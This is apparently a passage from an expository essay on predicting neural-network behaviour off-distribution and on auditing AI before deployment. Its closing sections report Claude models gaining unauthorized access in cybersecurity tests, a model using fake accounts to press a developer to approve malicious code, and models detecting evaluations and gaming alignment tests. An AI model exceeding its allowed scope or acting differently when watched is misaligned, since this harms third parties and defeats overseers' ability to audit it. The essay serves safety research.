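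Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject more than half of the new strings, but only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head. The head is therefore good evidence that a network leans towards nesting, but its absence is much weaker evidence that the network doesn't.

The researchers also tried to forecast the rules of networks they had held back. Each score below is the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other network, so guessing would score 0.5.

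| Basis of the forecast | New networks, known training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Training settings alone gave the best forecast when the forecaster had already seen how similarly trained networks turned out. Looking inside the network helped when its combination of depth and weight decay was new. That case is closer to auditing a new AI model, but the forecasts were also worse in that case.

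A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In training, a network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one, because the first auxiliary in each statement was always the main one. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

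Here the predictive head attends to the main auxiliary just before the network writes the question. Of the networks with this head, 76% favoured the main-verb rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that about 40% of the networks without the head favoured it, as did about two thirds of all 79 networks. So the head helps predict which rule a network will favour, though less than in the bracket experiment.

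### Patterns that forecast a rule and work against it

Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket networks need these heads by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over the string. Networks with violation-detecting heads usually became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, while those with sign-matching heads usually became better. So although sign-matching heads are more common in networks that lean towards nesting, they seem to interfere with it. The researchers suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on new strings.

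For this ablation result, the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on new strings, but the forecasts relied on behaviour on familiar ones. The groupings differ because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on new ones. When the researchers instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. So the patterns an auditor could have seen in advance mostly did come with attention that supported the rule. In the question-forming networks, ablating the telltale heads changed almost nothing. The researchers describe the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general law.

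The ablations lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed accuracy on new strings a lot. Across networks, the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). One possible reason is that the networks have backup mechanisms that compensate for the damage on familiar strings but are unreliable on new ones. An auditor who ablated a part, saw no change on familiar data and concluded that the part didn't matter could easily be wrong about unfamiliar data.

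### Checking one answer at a time

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a particular question correctly. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model still uses the steps that gave right answers on familiar questions.

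One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies in a given range. Earlier work had found that a language model solves this with two checks, one against the lower bound and one against the upper bound, and answers "yes" if the price passes both. The method then works as follows:

1. Using pairs of familiar questions in dollars, find where the model stores the result of each check. The right place is one where copying activations from one question into another changes the answer as the two-check account predicts.
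2. Ask the model a new kind of question, such as one with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign, and save the activations that hold the result of one check.
3. Paste them into the model while it works on familiar questions that it normally gets right.
4. Count how often the model then gives the answer that the two-check account predicts.

Suppose the new question is whether a 7-lira item costs between 5 and 10 lira, and the model answers "yes". If it used the two checks, both should have passed. On a familiar question, whether a $6 item costs between $8 and $12, the model normally answers "no" because $6 fails the lower-bound check. If the researchers replace that check's result with the one from the lira question, the answer should change to "yes". If this happens in nearly all the familiar questions they try, the lira question produced a clean "pass". If the answers are mixed, the model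 probably didn't process the lira question in the usual way, and its answer to that question is more likely to be wrong.

Let $V$ be the stored result of the check, $Y$ the answer, and $B$ everything else in the activations, which the researchers call background conditions. The method estimates how strongly $V$ determines $Y$ by averaging over those conditions:

$$P(Y \mid V) = \sum_B P(Y \mid V, B)\,P(B \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\big[P(Y \mid V, B)\big].$$

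The second step works because the researchers choose the familiar questions independently of the new one. In practice, they average over a sample of familiar questions. If 18 out of 20 give the expected answer, the score is 0.9.

They tested this on five tasks. Besides the price-range task, the model had to pick out the name that appears only once in a sentence, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. For each task, they chose two changes that lowered the model's accuracy but kept the task the same. The scores mean the same as before, but for ranking right answers above wrong ones. The earlier methods in the table use either the model's confidence in its answer or a probe trained to recognize right answers from activations.

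| Change to the questions | Model's accuracy | Best earlier method | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range: another currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Cities: labels in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Cities: all examples from one country | 90% → 78% | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exams: a misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
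| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation had the best score for eight of the ten changes and beat the earlier methods by 13.84% on average. The price task shows why the choice of activations matters. On familiar questions, a probe on the last token of the question predicted very accurately which answers were right, with a score of 0.96, but its score fell to 0.63 when the currency sign changed. The probe had presumably learned signs of a right answer that appeared only in dollar questions.

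The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence depended on how much the change lowered the model's accuracy. In one version of the city task, both solved examples came from a single country. With Vietnamese cities, accuracy hardly changed, and the model's confidence predicted as well as counterfactual simulation (both scored 0.93). With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Confidence then scored at most 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

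This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can help with a limited kind of prediction on unfamiliar inputs. The method has to run the model on the new question first, so it's closer to a monitor than to a forecast made before deployment. It predicts whether the answer is right, but not what a wrong answer will be. The tests also used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In ordinary use, wrong answers would usually be rarer, so a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

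A deeper limit is that a model can store a clear result that is wrong. If the researchers infer what a check's result should be from the model's own answer, a model that clearly but wrongly judges a price to be above the lower bound would appear to be working correctly. Inferring it from the question avoids this, but they must already know the correct result, which is easy for price ranges and much harder for questions nobody has solved.

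### Using a mechanism to mislead a model

An explanation can also lead researchers to an input that breaks the model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model that is good at predicting line breaks in fixed-width text. This task is harder than it sounds because the model receives tokens, which don't directly show how long a line is.

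They found that the model estimates how many characters have passed since the last line break, compares this count with the length of earlier lines, and determines whether the next word will fit. Some attention heads make the comparison by matching the current count to a slightly larger line width, which works for many different widths. The "manifolds" in the title are curves on which the model's activations represent these counts.

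The researchers then looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. These heads normally attend from one line break back to the previous one, but in some listings of code changes they attended to the symbol "@@", which marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count. To test the effect of this symbol, the researchers inserted "@@" into an ordinary passage without changing the length of the line. The model had given a line break a probability of 79% before the insertion. Afterwards the heads attended to "@@" as well, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction as expected.

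To check whether any odd insertion would have this effect, the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few that lowered it severely were mostly pairs that look like code or punctuation between items. The more the counting heads attended to a pair, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction. The trick also worked when the researchers asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

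This is the clearest case here of an internal explanation leading researchers to a new failure. But they would not have thought to try "@@" from the description "count the characters and compare" alone. They had to see how the same heads behave in code. As with the Sokoban network, the details of how this network carries out the general procedure were more useful for finding the failure than the procedure itself. Most of the researchers' tests used a single passage.

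### Explanations that only fit familiar data

Researchers often leave out those details first when they explain a network. They usually simplify it, for instance by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original on new inputs.

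Researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, to predict which type of bracket closes next. The network seemed to work out the depth at each position in its first layer, then use its second layer to look back to the most recent unmatched bracket. When the researchers reduced the activations that control this second step to four dimensions, the simplified network still made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unseen patterns, the original was nearly perfect but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so someone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated the network.

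Another simplification had the opposite problem, making the network look more capable than it was. It put all the attention on the bracket with the highest score, which is close to how a person would describe the algorithm. The simplified version matched the original well until the strings were nested more deeply than in training. On those deeper strings, the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better.

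The first simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the network needs on harder strings. These distinctions may account for little of the variation on familiar data, so they are easy to lose. Larger transformers trained on Java code showed a similar gap on other programming languages, though not on Java with deeper nesting. In one network, simplifying a single attention head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages.

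Labels for individual parts have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues describe a neuron in a translation system whose training data contains only male doctors. The neuron could represent "doctor" or "male", and more data of the same kind would not show which. They also cite a real case in which researchers used chat data to find a feature linked to refusing requests, but the feature failed to carry over to web text. *Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes networks, notes that some popular methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It argues that an explanation should predict when a model will generalize and when it will fail. Checking an explanation only on the data it came from, it argues, can create an illusion of understanding.

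### Does the explanation have to be causal?

Li and colleagues argue that if a pattern of attention reliably accompanies a rule, an observer can use it to predict behaviour without knowing whether the pattern helps to produce the rule. Other sciences often use correlations in this way. Red hair, for example, is associated with a different response to painkillers. Huang and colleagues, however, argue that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour, and their probes on other features tended to fail when the questions changed.

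These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups predict different things. Li's group uses what it knows about many similar networks to predict which rule a network follows, while Huang's group predicts whether one model's answer to one question is right. Finding a correlation across networks requires many networks whose behaviour on the new inputs is already known. Researchers can train 270 tiny transformers for this, but they won't train 270 copies of a leading language model. For a single large model, a causal account is therefore more practical, if researchers can find one.

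Even so, knowing that a part has a causal effect on familiar inputs isn't enough to predict what the network will do on new ones. In Li's ablations, the effect of removing a part on familiar strings was only weakly related to the effect on new strings. Huang's group found that some activations in early layers strongly affect the answer but don't predict well whether it's right, probably because the model computes them equally well whether its answer is right or wrong. In general, the places where pasting in activations had the most predictable effects also best predicted correctness, but this stopped being true when the effects were already almost perfectly predictable.

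Researchers can also find a mechanism that isn't meaningfully there. Geiger and colleagues discuss a mathematical result about what happens when researchers may use any mapping, however contrived, between a network's activations and an algorithm's steps. Under mild conditions, every network that solves a task then implements every algorithm for it. Huang's group avoids the extreme version of this problem by allowing only linear mappings. Critics have argued that even this kind of search can produce illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that the critics' definition of an illusion would also reject good explanations, and that the illusions the critics found came from how the critics trained and evaluated the method.

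When the goal is to predict behaviour, a more direct way to settle such disputes is to test each explanation on kinds of input that played no part in finding it. Short of a formal guarantee, correct predictions on those inputs are the best evidence for an explanation. Correlational and causal explanations can each pass or fail this test. Lee and colleagues rate attention patterns as failing all three of their criteria for a scientific explanation, including being predictive, but the bracket experiments show that attention can meet that criterion, at least in a toy setting.

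### Does this favour general algorithms?

Counterfactual simulation seems to predict what a network will do on inputs it has never seen. Huang's group found that it had the largest advantage on tasks with clear symbolic steps, such as comparing prices or picking out a name. Its advantage was smaller on the exam questions, which cover 57 subjects and share little except the multiple-choice format. The method needs a short list of steps to check, and a model that answers by adding up thousands of heuristics may not have one. The difference may also arise because researchers know much less about how models answer exam questions.

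In the bracket experiments, the attention test mainly distinguishes one general rule from another, rather than an algorithm from heuristics, because equal counts and nesting are both short rules that apply to strings of any length. The test can't identify the networks that fall back on the first-symbol heuristic. One-layer networks had no hierarchical heads whether they followed the equal-count rule or this heuristic, so an auditor would learn only that they don't follow the nesting rule.

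The simplified networks are evidence on the other side. In the code experiment, Friedman and colleagues found the largest gaps on the more algorithmic parts of the task, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the program. The gaps were smaller for spaces and standard keywords, where many nearby clues help. An algorithm may need one piece of information to be exactly right, so a slightly wrong account of it can fail badly. Losing some detail may matter less when many rough clues add up to an answer. An algorithm's short description makes the network easier to predict only if it accurately describes how the network works.

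A competition now under way, the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the practical problem. Entrants get a strong mathematical language model and an olympiad-level problem that it solved. They have to predict from the model's internals and behaviour whether it would still succeed if the problem changed, for instance if a triangle had different side lengths. Guessing would be right half the time. In early trials on one model with eight billion weights, a classifier based on the model's internal signs of confidence was right 69% of the time. A probe on its activations was right 58% of the time, a lead over guessing that is barely larger than the variation between test runs.

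## Which kind of network is harder to audit before deployment?

An audit before deployment has four tasks: finding inputs on which a network fails, bounding how often it fails, foreseeing how bad a failure could be, and checking that a repair worked. The same network can be easy to audit in one respect and hard in another. For example, testing Network B, the invented network that adds by voting, on one four-digit sum reveals that it fails, but repairing it is much harder. Extending its size rules to four-digit numbers in the same pattern would take 1,800 bands for each number, and therefore 3.24 million rules, any of which could be wrong by itself.

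### What an auditor learns from 10,000 clean tests

Suppose a network fails on a share $p$ of the inputs from some source, and an auditor tests it on $n$ inputs drawn independently from that source. The chance that it passes every test is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

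The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a network passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.03% of such inputs. That still allows up to 300 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the network works, so a heuristic ensemble is no harder to audit than a general algorithm when the task is to bound how often a network fails on familiar kinds of input.

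The calculation depends on where the inputs come from. If no input is more than $w$ times as common in use as in the tests, the bound becomes $3w/n$. With $w = 10$, the 10,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.3%, which may be good enough. But the runs of consecutive integers that some sorting networks failed on made up only $2.4 \times 10^{-23}$ of random lists. If 1% of the lists in use were runs like these, $w$ would be about $4 \times 10^{20}$ and the bound would be useless.

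Auditors can also be wrong about what they have sampled. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, which staff could not have found by reading the original 141,000 more carefully. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

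Random testing is an inefficient way to check a repair. If a fault affects one input in 10,000 and the repair did nothing, 10,000 new random tests would still miss the fault 37% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 tests. An auditor who knows what triggers the fault can test those inputs directly and needs far fewer tests.

### From a mechanism to a proof

Running a network on every possible input would make statistics unnecessary, but this is feasible only for tiny networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to get a guarantee with less computation, using what they knew about a network's mechanism to prove that it gives the right answer on at least a certain share of all inputs.

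Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a different seed, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. Each network had a single attention head and no neurons. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number smaller by one, and it copies whatever it attends to into the answer, so the network normally outputs the largest number.

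Take the list 12, 40, 7, 9. The network reads out its answer at the last position, so the last number plays a special role. Keep the largest number (40) and the last number (9) fixed, and compare the right answer with some wrong one. Let $c(x)$ be how much each appearance of the number $x$ adds to the right answer's lead, weighted by the attention that $x$ gets. Leaving aside the small effects of position, the right answer beats the wrong one if

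$$c(12) + c(40) + c(7) + c(9) > 0.$$

Now suppose the auditor has already checked the lists 12, 40, 12, 9 and 7, 40, 7, 9, and the right answer won on both:

$$2c(12) + c(40) + c(9) > 0, \qquad 2c(7) + c(40) + c(9) > 0.$$

Adding these two lines and dividing by two gives the condition for the original list, so the auditor doesn't need to run the network on it. The same argument works for every other list, so it's enough to check lists that contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one more). There are fewer than 90,000 such combinations, and the proof accounts for position by assuming the least favourable order.

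This is the "cubic" proof in the table below, named after how the computation it needs grows with the range of numbers. The "sub-cubic" proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so the auditor can group all sufficiently small numbers and check only the worst case.

| Proof | Estimated operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
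| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of combining parts | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Brute force, which runs the network on every list, takes about four million times as much compute as the cubic proof. The gap grows with the length of the list. By the paper's formulas, going from four numbers to eight would multiply the compute for brute force by about 33 million and the compute for the cubic proof by four.

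The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the share that the auditor can prove falls as the proof gets shorter, because shorter proofs replace details of the network with worst-case assumptions. Suppose two parts of a network add to the right answer's lead. On every input, one part adds 1 and the other adds 5, but which part adds 5 varies, so the lead is always 6. An auditor who works out the worst case for each part separately gets 1 + 1 = 2, a combination that never happens. A trick that avoids some of this underestimation accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2%.

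The parts of a network that the auditor can't explain make the problem worse. The rule that larger numbers get more attention describes the attention pattern with only a small error. But the pattern is the product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors would combine in the worst possible way. Their bound on the total error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof gave no useful guarantee. They call the leftover errors structureless noise and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they stay small in practice.

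If a heuristic ensemble has $m$ unexplained terms of equal size with random signs, they typically add up to about $\sqrt{m}$ times one term, but in the worst case they add up to $m$ times one term. For the roughly 3,200 neurons that Llama3-8B uses for an arithmetic operation, the worst case would be about 57 times the typical one. A proof would have to use the worst case for the unlabeled neurons and for whatever the other neurons' approximate labels leave out.

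These proofs add nothing to ordinary tests of average accuracy. If an auditor tested one of these networks on 10,000 random lists and found eight errors, which is about the expected number, they could be 95% confident that its accuracy was above 99.8%, a much better figure than 95.3%. The cubic proof has the advantage of certifying particular lists. If a list passes, the network is sure to get it right, even if the list was rare in testing and becomes common in use. An auditor would want this guarantee for unfamiliar inputs, as long as they can say in advance which inputs those might be and what the right answers are.

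Researchers can also use the proofs to grade explanations. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a more accurate explanation of a mechanism allows a higher bound, and a simpler one allows a shorter proof. In one type of sub-cubic proof, Gross and colleagues found that the bound tended to be higher for networks whose attention fitted the simple description more closely.

So far this evidence comes from a toy task. Nikankin's group found the arithmetic heuristics in neurons, which these networks didn't have, so the experiment doesn't show how badly such a proof would go for a real ensemble of heuristics. Estimating how errors typically combine, instead of assuming the worst, could get around the noise, but it would no longer give a strict guarantee. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, is pursuing something similar. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations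 and surprise accounting* describes the aim as verifying that a network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations.

### Why ensembles might be harder

Ensembles are arguably harder to audit because they have no short specification. An auditor can check a column-addition circuit against a description of column addition, but for an ensemble of 3,200 neurons, the auditor has to check the individual rules and then how they combine. Those neurons form about 5.1 million pairs, not counting larger groups. Training adjusted the rules to work together only on familiar inputs. On an unfamiliar input, rules that never fired together in training may do so, and mistakes that used to cancel out may no longer cancel.

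Repairs to a network that runs many heuristics are also less likely to generalize. If someone corrects the carry in a column-addition circuit, the correction applies to every column. Correcting one heuristic may fix only the cases that heuristic covers. For example, KataGo's developer trained it against attacks that use rings of stones, but an attack with a larger ring still beat it.

Researchers have sometimes stopped models from relying on heuristics. Lee and colleagues discuss models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On popular data sets, such models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences, so they must have been using shortcuts. Researchers tried various changes to the data and training, and several removed the shortcuts or kept models from learning them. But people first had to discover the shortcuts by trial and error.

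It would be better to find and correct the faulty part inside the network. This has worked in one medical case, where doctors could inspect and correct the intermediate concepts that a model used to read knee X-rays. Experts had labelled those concepts for that purpose. Without such labels, the methods that Lee and colleagues review are much less reliable. Changing one internal feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features can also appear to control the same behaviour, so the auditor can't tell which one to fix.

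The main weakness in the case against ensembles is that an auditor needs to predict a network's behaviour, which doesn't always require listing its rules. An ensemble's errors may have a short description even if its mechanism doesn't, as with the carry errors of small language models. Nobody knows how common such descriptions are.

Many of an ensemble's errors may also be local. A faulty rule for one corner of the Othello board can leave the rest of the board unaffected. This limits the harm from any one fault, and the faults that matter in ordinary use show up at a steady rate in ordinary tests. Locality is probably the biggest advantage of ensembles for an auditor. But a heuristic can also apply widely, as Leela's preference for safe moves does across thousands of puzzles. And an error that is local in the network can have wider effects. In the Manhattan experiments, one forced turn was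 usually enough to ruin the whole route.

### Why general algorithms might be harder

A short specification of a goal-directed algorithm can describe the whole procedure without saying what the goal is. "Plan a path to X and follow it" does this, and X is the most important part. If the network learned the wrong X in training, as the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin did, it can pass every test in which the intended and learned goals agree and still be wrong wherever they differ.

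This matters most for the severity of failures. Imagine two networks that each answer a million requests a day and that each fail, over the long run, on one request in 10,000. Network C's failures are scattered, about 100 of them every day. Network D has a single flaw that makes it fail on every request when circumstances change, which happens on one day in 10,000. An auditor who runs 10,000 tests on an ordinary day has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of C's failures and no chance of seeing D's. The $3/n$ rule doesn't help with D, because 10,000 tests on the same day amount to only one sample of the circumstances in which the network will operate.

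C's users would also learn about its failures gradually and could adjust, while D's users would see it work well for years and then fail a million times at once.

However, a flaw that extends everywhere should be easy to find. Moving the coin once is enough to reveal the CoinRun agent's flaw. An auditor who suspects a particular wrong goal can design a situation that separates it from the intended one, and the result will help predict what the network does in many other situations. The flaw may also be easier to fix, since moving the coin in only 2% of the training levels made a large difference. If each network really had a single, well-defined goal, this would be a strong argument that general algorithms are easier to audit.

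This kind of test assumes that the auditor can guess which wrong goal the network might have learned and build a situation that tests for it. The developers of a maze agent might not have guessed that it would follow colour over shape. Other situations are hard to build. For instance, to find out what a model does when nobody is watching, the auditor has to observe it in a test that it mistakes for unmonitored use.

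Crossing the two kinds of network with what the auditor knows gives four cases:

| | Auditor knows the mechanism | Auditor has only test results |
|---|---|---|
| **General algorithm** | Can predict answers across the domain, after measuring the working range and identifying any goal | Can bound failures on familiar inputs, but one hidden flaw could affect every new situation |
| **Heuristic ensemble** | Can pick out risky inputs if the errors follow a simple rule, and otherwise has thousands of terms to add up | Can bound failures on familiar inputs, but has to test each new kind of input separately |

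The top right case is the most worrying in terms of severity. Finding all the failures and checking repairs are probably hardest in the bottom right, because one test result is so little help in predicting the next. In both rows, the auditor is much better off in the left column than in the right. An auditor with only test results can't tell which row the network is in, and so has to plan for both scattered failures and a single widespread one.

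### How audits of leading models stand

Audits of the most capable models are mostly limited to the right-hand column. Developers plan for both kinds of failure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals separately with "pervasive" and "context-dependent" misalignment. Misalignment here means roughly that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. For the context-dependent kind, it argues only that the expected harm is low.

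Its confidence in its safeguards follows the opposite pattern. It rates them as likely to prevent a catastrophe from context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment. This fits the contrast between networks C and D, although "pervasive" describes a model's behaviour rather than its mechanism, so a model made entirely of heuristics could in principle be misaligned everywhere.

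METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there was one.

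METR's agreement rests mainly on one of the four tasks, judging severity. The auditors couldn't establish how often the models might act on wrong aims, so they relied on a judgment of how much damage the models could do. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

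An argument that relies on a model's limited capability needs an upper limit on what the model can do, and tests are getting worse at providing one. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound. The model did too well for the tests to provide one. Based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

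In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, based on a separate assessment with much more access to Anthropic's private data. It added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If limited capability is the main reason to expect no catastrophe, that reason will likely weaken with each new generation of models.

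A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute shows how hard it can be to check a repair. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

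Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More runs of the same test wouldn't settle this. Even 43 runs without a failure would only put the failure rate below about 7%, and only for situations that the model classifies as the same kind of test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results for current models, including o3.

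The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it's hard to tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks just mean that training taught the models to game them. On this view, it is too early to talk of auditing, because there isn't yet an agreed standard to audit against.

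For now, inspecting a network's internals can fill only part of the gap. In a recent survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) give methods for uncovering internal mechanisms a medium-to-low rating for scaling to large networks, and list poor performance under distribution shift as their main limitation. This is a problem for auditors, who mostly need these methods for unfamiliar inputs.

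Two of the largest interpretability teams have also stopped aiming mainly at complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, writing that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to get. This makes compact proofs less promising, because they need something close to a complete account.

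Lindsey is more optimistic about tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses them to build monitors for deployed models and to investigate what a model was "thinking" after an incident. They are increasingly needed because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. But Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. They are also mostly useful after deployment rather than in an audit beforehand, since a monitor can catch a failure as it happens even if nobody foresaw it.
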